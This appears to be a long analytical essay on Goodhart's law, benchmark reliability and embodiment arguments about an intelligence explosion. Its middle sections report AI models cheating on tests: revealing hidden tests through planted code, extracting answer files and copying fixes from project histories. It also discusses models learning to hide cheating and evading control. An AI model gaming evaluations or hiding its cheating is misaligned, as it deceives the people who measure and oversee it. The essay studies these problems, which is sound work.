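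Suppose an hour of effort adds one point to the score when the AI spends it on the task, and three points when the AI spends it on influencing the scorer. Training for a high score then shifts all the effort to the scorer, and performance on the task stops improving however many hours are available. A more capable AI will also find more ways to influence the scorer, so the gap between its score and its actual performance grows with its ability.

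Kwa and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the scorer is reliable. In the paper's toy example, an AI under such a limit can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how extreme the cheating is. Once the score is high, the AI can raise it further with the least change in behaviour by cheating more extremely and letting quality fall.

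Tampering with a test takes skill. An AI that learned to do it might have become much better at breaking into software without improving at chess, so a corrupted score doesn't show that an AI is harmless.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured these effects in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values), which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

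With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n the curve was:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

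Independent normal error can't produce such a curve, because it only scales the gain down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation takes the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

The peak can move, and in the 2022 experiments larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. The larger of two language models overoptimised no more than the smaller one, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites later work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across model sizes and training methods, including those without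 a separate reward model.

Retraining the proxy on fresh judgements also helps, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten would add as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, again with a model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

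Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much real gain a given amount of outside feedback can support. In their model, the feedback consists of M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and the gain in true quality is at most:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The bound holds however cleverly the AI uses the comparisons. If p is 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, doubling the bound for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

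The theorem doesn't prove Reed's conclusion, because it assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the rest. Under that assumption, comparing some answers gives no information about the others, but Reed and his opponents disagree about whether an AI can learn about unseen cases from those it has seen.

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues is more informative because they tested their proxies on questions outside the training data. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. The best achievable gain rose about as slowly as the theorem predicts, and far more slowly than the number of comparisons. (For the smallest proxy, the logarithm and its square root fit the data almost equally well.) However, the experiment measured how well a proxy picks among answers that a fixed model had already written, and a model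 that learns from feedback can write new ones.

### A general limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law sets a limit for all general-purpose AI, because a trained system never does quite what its developer intends. Models, data and computing power are finite, so the system doesn't fully satisfy its formal objective. That objective is also only a proxy, because nobody can write down human intentions completely. Citing mathematical work on tails, they conclude that the harmful case, in which further optimisation makes the true outcome worse, is a "plausible default" for such systems. Nobody can locate in advance the point where this harm begins, so they want developers to stop optimising before reaching it.

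The mathematical results don't prove that optimising against a test is usually harmful. They cover only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant tails can't be known. In the same results, optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. AI research might fit that case if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest and the tests aren't wildly wrong.

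More importantly for an intelligence explosion, the argument contains no estimate of how fast AI can improve. Nobody can locate the breaking point, which might lie just beyond today's systems or far beyond human ability. The goal in the argument is also everything the developer wants, including truthfulness and fairness, rather than ability alone, so a system can get worse by that standard while becoming more capable. Maier and colleagues expect strongly optimised systems to get better at planning and at evading control, and they name the automation of AI R&D as one path to losing control of them. If they are right, Goodhart's law makes rapid self-improvement more dangerous without slowing it.

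### Exact checks, fresh tests and self-play

Some tests have almost no error. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and a computer can test a program by running it. An AI can try a million proofs and keep one that passes, and that proof will be valid. Reinforcement learning on such tasks avoids the problem Gao and colleagues studied, in which a learned scorer becomes unreliable on unusual answers.

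I think exact checking is the best reply to Reed, as far as it reaches.

Automatic checking covers much of mathematics and programming, the skills that AI research uses most. But it is exact only about the property it checks. A proof assistant doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, and running a program on a few hundred inputs doesn't show that it works on the rest or that anyone could maintain it. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular programming benchmark.

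Developers can also hold tests back and write new ones. In the first worked example, the winner would average 2.3 on a second test instead of 4.6, which would show the company how much of the gain was real. This works well against noise and against skills that help on only one test. It works less well against errors that the old and new tests share, such as scoring long answers too highly. Someone also has to write the new tests. If the AI writes them, Reed's objection applies again, because the AI would have to recognise success at tasks it doesn't yet understand.

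An AI can become superhuman at a task by playing against itself, without any contact with the world. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way from the rules alone, then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had to supply harder tests during training, because its opponent improved as fast as it did and the rules of Go determined who won. This method needs rules that define success completely, which medicine and management don't have.

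Finally, AI companies use their own models for programming. Reed concedes this in a footnote, calling coding a clear exception, along with some marketing, communications and legal work. If a new model scores well but writes poor code, the company's own engineers may find out as soon as they use it. This internal use is a form of deployment that can correct a misleading programming benchmark, but it can't show whether the model has become any better at treating patients.

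## How far do test scores depart from results outside the tests?

Researchers have measured the gap most carefully in programming. Reed claims that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This matches the main finding of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. An AI reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits in with the rest of the project.

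METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches (proposed changes) by five AI models, the newest from late 2025, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every approval rate by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average approval rate was 24 percentage points below their average benchmark score.

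Some rejected patches were only untidy, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions could prevent many of the complaints. The sample covers only three projects and no model from 2026.

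### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject correct answers, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that no one could infer from the problem description. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

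That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. (METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem out of 27, but METR hadn't singled out problems that a strong model kept failing.)

OpenAI also found an error that inflates scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes for the name of a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting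 them and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. (An informal audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.) Many of the faults were again overly strict tests and missing instructions, but OpenAI's human reviewers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score came from them, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the total.

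Some models also looked up the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). When Cursor restricted access to the web and to the record of changes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

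On these figures, retrieved answers accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell only 14 points without them. The model could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had copied, so copying inflated its score by far less than 55 points.

### How cheating changes a time horizon

METR (2026) found a larger distortion when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

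The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest gives Sol credit for programming it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic.

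Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI R&D. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on more test scores to make up for a failed test.

An AI company that selected models by the uncorrected score would have mistaken Sol for a major advance, which is the error Reed expects automated researchers to make. However, METR noticed the cheating, and it had access to Sol's step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had avoided training to look acceptable. If a company did train its models' reasoning to look acceptable, the models might learn to hide their cheating, which would make scores much harder to correct.

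### From writing code to releasing software

Code that passes review still has to become software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed.

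The tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Together they raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions of the software) rose by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the third generation, because those agents can't release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits from the first two generations.

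The contrast is sharpest for lines of code. The agents that work alongside a developer raised lines written by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, the kind that matters most inside an AI company.

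The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to people, who still review the changes and decide what to release, so even a perfect programming AI would have to wait for them. The study is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks give a misleading picture of skill, but strong evidence that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of what it achieves. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an article in *Science*, similarly reports that AI writes an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised total code contributions by only 3.6%. Anthropic's report that AI writes over 80% of the company's code should be read with caution for the same reason.

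### Learning unfamiliar games

Reed's argument would be weaker if AI could learn new tasks from very little practice, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure this ability. Its simple turn-based puzzle games have no instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Wasted actions lower the score, so a player who learns from a few tries does better than one who tries everything.

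To set a human standard for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning and condensed the record of the game when it grew too long.

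OpenAI had complained about the generic setup two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI found that the setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of Sol's apparent inability to learn therefore came from the test setup's limits on its memory.

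Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement between two models released a few months apart.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This is the best evidence so far against the view that AI needs far more practice than people do. But the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and a move takes effect at once, whereas a manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision worked, and even then not know why. A developer could also prepare a model by training it on many games of the same style. ARC Prize says that the benchmark doesn't represent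 the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. By early August 2026, OpenAI had announced that Astra had settled ten open mathematical problems, with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem, and that none of the proofs had been peer reviewed. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

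In its August announcement, OpenAI also didn't disclose how often Astra had failed. It acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success but didn't say how many, an omission that eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized. A handful of successes could come from a capable model or from a huge number of attempts.

Epoch AI counted failures as well as successes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, selected 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. He included only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch gave each of five AI models one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

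Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, and the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Two out of 68 is a low rate, but mathematicians had failed to find either result. The scoring is also strict, because a model has to write its proof in Lean. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

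By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch lists solutions by anyone and doesn't know what the outside attempts cost or how many failed, so the rise from five to 17 isn't a rise in any model's score. But it would be hard to explain so many new proofs as skill at taking tests. The proofs are in mathematics, where exact checking works best, so they provide little evidence about fields without it.

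### Persuading people to donate

Persuasion has no exact check, and its results depend on how people react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

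The stakes were small, and the canvassers had to type, although canvassing usually happens face to face. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

In the same team's experiments on political opinions, the AI seems to have won by making more claims. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In Hutter's terms, this looks more like faster thinking than better thinking.

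The result is consistent with Reed's argument. He already treats some marketing and communications work as an exception, and in the donation experiment the researchers told the AI to use a strategy that had worked in earlier experiments on people. The AI was therefore drawing on real-world feedback that others had collected. Still, the result shows that AI can beat professionals at some tasks that a computer doesn't mark. During 2026, AI agents being tested also broke into outside organisations' real systems, so their hacking skills worked outside the exercises too.

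### Is the gap widening?

If AI were heading for a Goodhart singularity, scores would keep rising while results outside the tests levelled off. METR's review of patches is weak evidence of movement in that direction. The maintainers' approval rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR includes only models that were the best of their time. It also reverses in one of the three projects.

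In the GitHub data, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that work alongside developers raised commits by roughly another 75% and releases by another 20%. With both generations of tools, the percentage rise in releases was a little over a quarter of the rise in commits. The absolute difference grew, but better tools still led to more finished software. App use, however, stayed flat while the supply of apps grew.

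Cheating has made uncorrected scores much less reliable. According to gentic.news, a news aggregator, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if cheating counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates were 11.3 hours and over 270 hours. Counting cheating as success therefore multiplied the estimate by about two for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for Sol. The time horizon also doubled between the two models when cheating didn't count as success, but Sol's confidence interval is so wide that the true increase could be much larger or close to zero.

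In programming, scores are becoming less trustworthy while real ability continues to rise, perhaps more slowly than the scores. In mathematics, the new proofs suggest that real results are catching up with the tests. Neither trend can settle Reed's argument, because he expects progress in fields with good automatic checks. To find out whether the gap between scores and real results is growing in fields such as medicine or management, researchers would need to compare several generations of models on both a benchmark and the results of actual work.

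## Does intelligence need a body or a world to act in?

Reed's objection is about data: AI companies have no records of most kinds of work, so their models can't practise it. Other critics tie intelligence to the body, and on their view a computer could have all the data in the world and still lack something. The embodiment thesis covers three claims that people often run together:

1. A body is part of what intelligence is.
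2. A mind needs a body to develop intelligence.
3. A mind needs a body to use its intelligence.

These claims have different consequences for an intelligence explosion. If a body is part of intelligence by definition, a computer without one isn't intelligent, but it might still design better computers. If a mind needs a body only while it learns, one robot could do the learning and engineers could copy the result onto a million machines. If a mind needs a body whenever it acts, copying doesn't remove that need, and self-improvement can't go faster than the physical work it depends on.

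The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI on related grounds in the 1960s, when AI programs followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that human expertise is mostly know-how, such as recognising a face or driving a car, and that it depends on a background of goals, bodily experience and culture that nobody can write down as rules. Much of this argument doesn't apply to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing the rules, but the part about bodies and goals may still apply.

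Two works from 1991 gave the body a larger role. According to Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world merely make it more practical. A robot could have both perception and action. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch's *The Embodied Mind* treated thinking as something a living body does in its surroundings, which is closer to the claim that a body is part of intelligence itself.

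Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, objects to the way this tradition separates the brain from the body. The brain is part of the body, and the retina starts processing an image before any signal reaches the rest of the brain. Computation on a chip is also a physical process, so in practice no intelligence is disembodied. Brock, himself a roboticist, still accepts the tradition's idea that intelligence arises from an agent's interaction with its environment. If he is right, what a data centre is connected to matters more than whether it has a body.

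### Heylighen's brain in a vat

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) used the embodiment thesis to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was responding to David Chalmers, who had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain kept alive without a body, which Heylighen applies to a computer that works on its own programs to become more intelligent.

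Heylighen sees intelligence as continuous adaptation. A creature acts, perceives what happened and corrects itself, and it can never stop because the world keeps changing in ways it didn't foresee. These corrections depend on a large flow of information in through sensors such as eyes and out through effectors such as hands, and a faster processor speeds up only the thinking in between.

Suppose a creature takes ten seconds to sense, think and act, and thinking takes six of those seconds. An infinitely fast processor would cut the cycle to four seconds, so the creature would adapt only 2.5 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from better sensors and effectors.

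Heylighen then considers a system with no contact with the world. It can only apply its methods repeatedly to its own output, and he argues that this process settles at a fixed point, a value that the operation leaves unchanged. For example, if you start with 1,000 and keep taking square roots, the numbers fall towards 1, which is its own square root. His second example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to itself, it might double its speed the first time, then gain a factor of 1.3, then 1.1. Together these gains would make it about 2.9 times as fast, and if they kept shrinking at the same rate, it would never get much beyond three times its original speed.

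He concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a "Global Brain", a network of people, computers and other technologies that organises itself.

The sensor and effector argument is sound for some kinds of work and weak for others. Surgeons and farmers spend much of their time waiting on physical processes, while mathematicians spend almost all of theirs thinking. AI research is in between, because researchers have to wait for experiments, but the experiments run on computers.

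In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his original article, Chalmers briefly answered Heylighen. If embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, he wrote, AI "can simply build them in". Engineers could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values would slow an explosion, because values need a rich environment. Chalmers replied that an AI with a rich environment would not have this problem.

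That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible, but Chalmers was defending a much slower explosion than the one people expect in 2026. He thought human-level AI would arrive within centuries and each later stage within decades, and his rough estimate allowed an extra century for simulating embodiment and interactions with the environment. An AI company that had to build in a body and a culture might well succeed, but if the work took even twenty years, Heylighen would be right about this decade.

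### Does closed self-improvement have to stop?

Heylighen's fixed-point argument has two gaps. Some repeated processes have no fixed point, and those that do can start far from it.

| Rule for the next value | Start | Next four values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1,000 | 31.6, 5.6, 2.4, 1.5 | Settles at 1 |
| x + 1/x | 1 | 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.2 | Grows without limit |
| √(1,000,000 × x) | 1 | 1,000, 31,623, 177,828, 421,697 | Settles at 1,000,000 |

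With the rule x + 1/x, each gain is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually passes any number, reaching 100 after about 5,000 steps. The last rule also uses a square root, but it levels off at a million times its starting value, and the first step multiplies that value by a thousand. If an AI improved itself by a rule like this, there would still be an intelligence explosion, even though Heylighen would be right that the improvement must stop.

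A supercompiler, which is a program that optimizes other programs, is a better model of self-improvement than the square root, which makes any number above 1 smaller. But a supercompiler has to preserve what a program does, so rewriting itself can only make it faster at the job it already had. AI researchers change what a system can do, so AlphaGo Zero's self-play is a closer comparison. It repeated one procedure on its own output, with no sensors or effectors. If that process has a fixed point, it is far above the level of the best human players, although the system did have the rules of Go to determine who won each game.

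In the same symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the objection about ever smaller improvements before Walsh did. Chalmers replied that his argument already assumes that each generation improves on the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers the mathematical point, but the argument then depends on that assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by the same amount. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators examined it.

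A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks showed why the thesis needs support. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher who was better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ in both respects.

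Chalmers also argues that human ability is unlikely to be near the maximum. Evolution reached our level of intelligence through an undirected process, and it would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed to support a civilisation were close to the maximum possible. So a closed system might stall, but Heylighen gives no reason to expect it to stall near the human level.

### Chollet's octopus

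François Chollet made a related case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that self-improving AI would be dangerous, answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

Chollet's main claim was that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture, so nobody can increase it very far by improving the brain alone. He compared the attempt to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. He supported the claim with several examples:

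- A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. It comes with built-in assumptions about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.
- Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and can no longer learn language when they return to society.
- If brains were what limited achievement, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else. Mostly they don't.
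- A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had a language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few problems to work on.

Chollet credits civilisation as a whole, rather than individual minds, with solving problems. Reaching the point of building AI took billions of brains, along with books, mathematics and computers, so he thinks a single AI could no more build its successor alone than a single person could build an AI. Civilisation has also been improving its own tools for thousands of years, and in his view this has produced only steady, linear progress.

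He later put the point more simply in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and many people of equal ability never get that chance. Whenever one part of the system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

The octopus is the only one of Chollet's examples that is mainly about bodies. The others are about upbringing, opportunity and accumulated knowledge, which a computer might get without a body. Chollet therefore makes a stronger case that intelligence needs a world to act in than that it needs a body.

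### Yudkowsky's answers

Chollet had also denied that general intelligence exists, on the strength of the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem says that, averaged over all possible problems, no method beats random guessing. Yudkowsky replies that almost all of those possible problems have no pattern in them, while the actual universe is full of patterns. He uses a coin of unknown bias as an illustration. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives this probability of heads on the next flip:

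(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67%. A program that always predicts 73% will beat Laplace's rule if the coin has exactly that bias, though its advantage mostly disappears within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin has a 7% chance of heads, the fixed program predicts very badly, while Laplace's rule soon does well. A person is more general still, because if heads and tails strictly alternate, a person will notice the pattern and predict the next flip, while Laplace's rule keeps giving about 50%.

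The no-free-lunch theorem does not support Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, no prediction method could beat a plain guess. In an orderly world, though, some learners cope with many more situations than others, and an intelligence explosion requires only that kind of generality. Chollet's own 2019 definition of intelligence also treats some learners as better than others.

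A learner needs some experience before it can predict a coin or control an unfamiliar body, but that doesn't mean it needs much. An AI might take three days to learn to use eight arms, or it might take thirty years, and Chollet's octopus example doesn't establish which. Yudkowsky adds that people already learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them for. The focus on how much experience a learner needs seems to me the most useful part of the exchange, because it turns a question about the nature of intelligence into one about quantities that researchers can measure.

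He responds to the example of feral children by arguing that there was no selection pressure for a brain that develops in isolation, since human children nearly always grow up among people. Feral children's failure to develop normally shows that human brains rely on other people, but not how much information those people supply or that an engineer couldn't supply it another way.

Yudkowsky responds to the example of high-IQ people by arguing that humans differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that no primate could. Anyone who argues that more brainpower brings little benefit has to explain why humans do so much better than chimpanzees.

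Yudkowsky doesn't fully answer Chollet's point that people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as modern engineers but built no rockets. Better brains made human culture possible, but that culture took thousands of years to produce spacecraft. The main disagreement is over how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes directly from brains and how much from what those brains slowly accumulated. For AI, Yudkowsky has already turned out partly right, because a language model learns much of written culture in training and doesn't have to spend thousands of years rebuilding it. But to add to that culture, it would still have to make new discoveries rather than copy existing ones.

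Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning, and he points out that civilisation taught itself without an outside teacher. Civilisation, however, learned from failures in the physical world, such as when crops failed, bridges fell down and patients died. AlphaGo Zero could get its feedback from the rules of Go, but a system that taught itself medicine would need patients, or a simulation of patients that was already accurate.

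Yudkowsky argues more convincingly against the idea that only civilisation can solve hard problems. In Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Large groups of people combine their abilities poorly because they can only exchange information slowly, by talking and writing. AI systems might pool their work more efficiently. Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have no better access to physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, not 1,000. The number is invented, but any speed-up near that size would meet the definition that Chan and colleagues use.

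Chollet also treats an AI as one more individual in his argument about civilisation. But a company that can run a million copies of a model, each with access to much of human knowledge, has something closer to a second civilisation.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between Chollet's and Yudkowsky's in a December 2017 post on the blog *Windows on Theory*. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains anyone's influence on history, citing William James Sidis, a famous prodigy who had a rather sad life. But he thought that a large and fast enough simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery. He also rejected the claim that progress is linear, arguing that science has been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when physics produces better computers and computers help physicists. Yudkowsky, by contrast, agrees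 with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, and blames human bureaucracy.

### Do algorithms lack something that living things have?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that no program on a digital computer can be a true agent, even inside a robot, so Chalmers's advice to build in a body wouldn't satisfy him. Jaeger counts the ability to set one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so by his definition an algorithm can't have that either.

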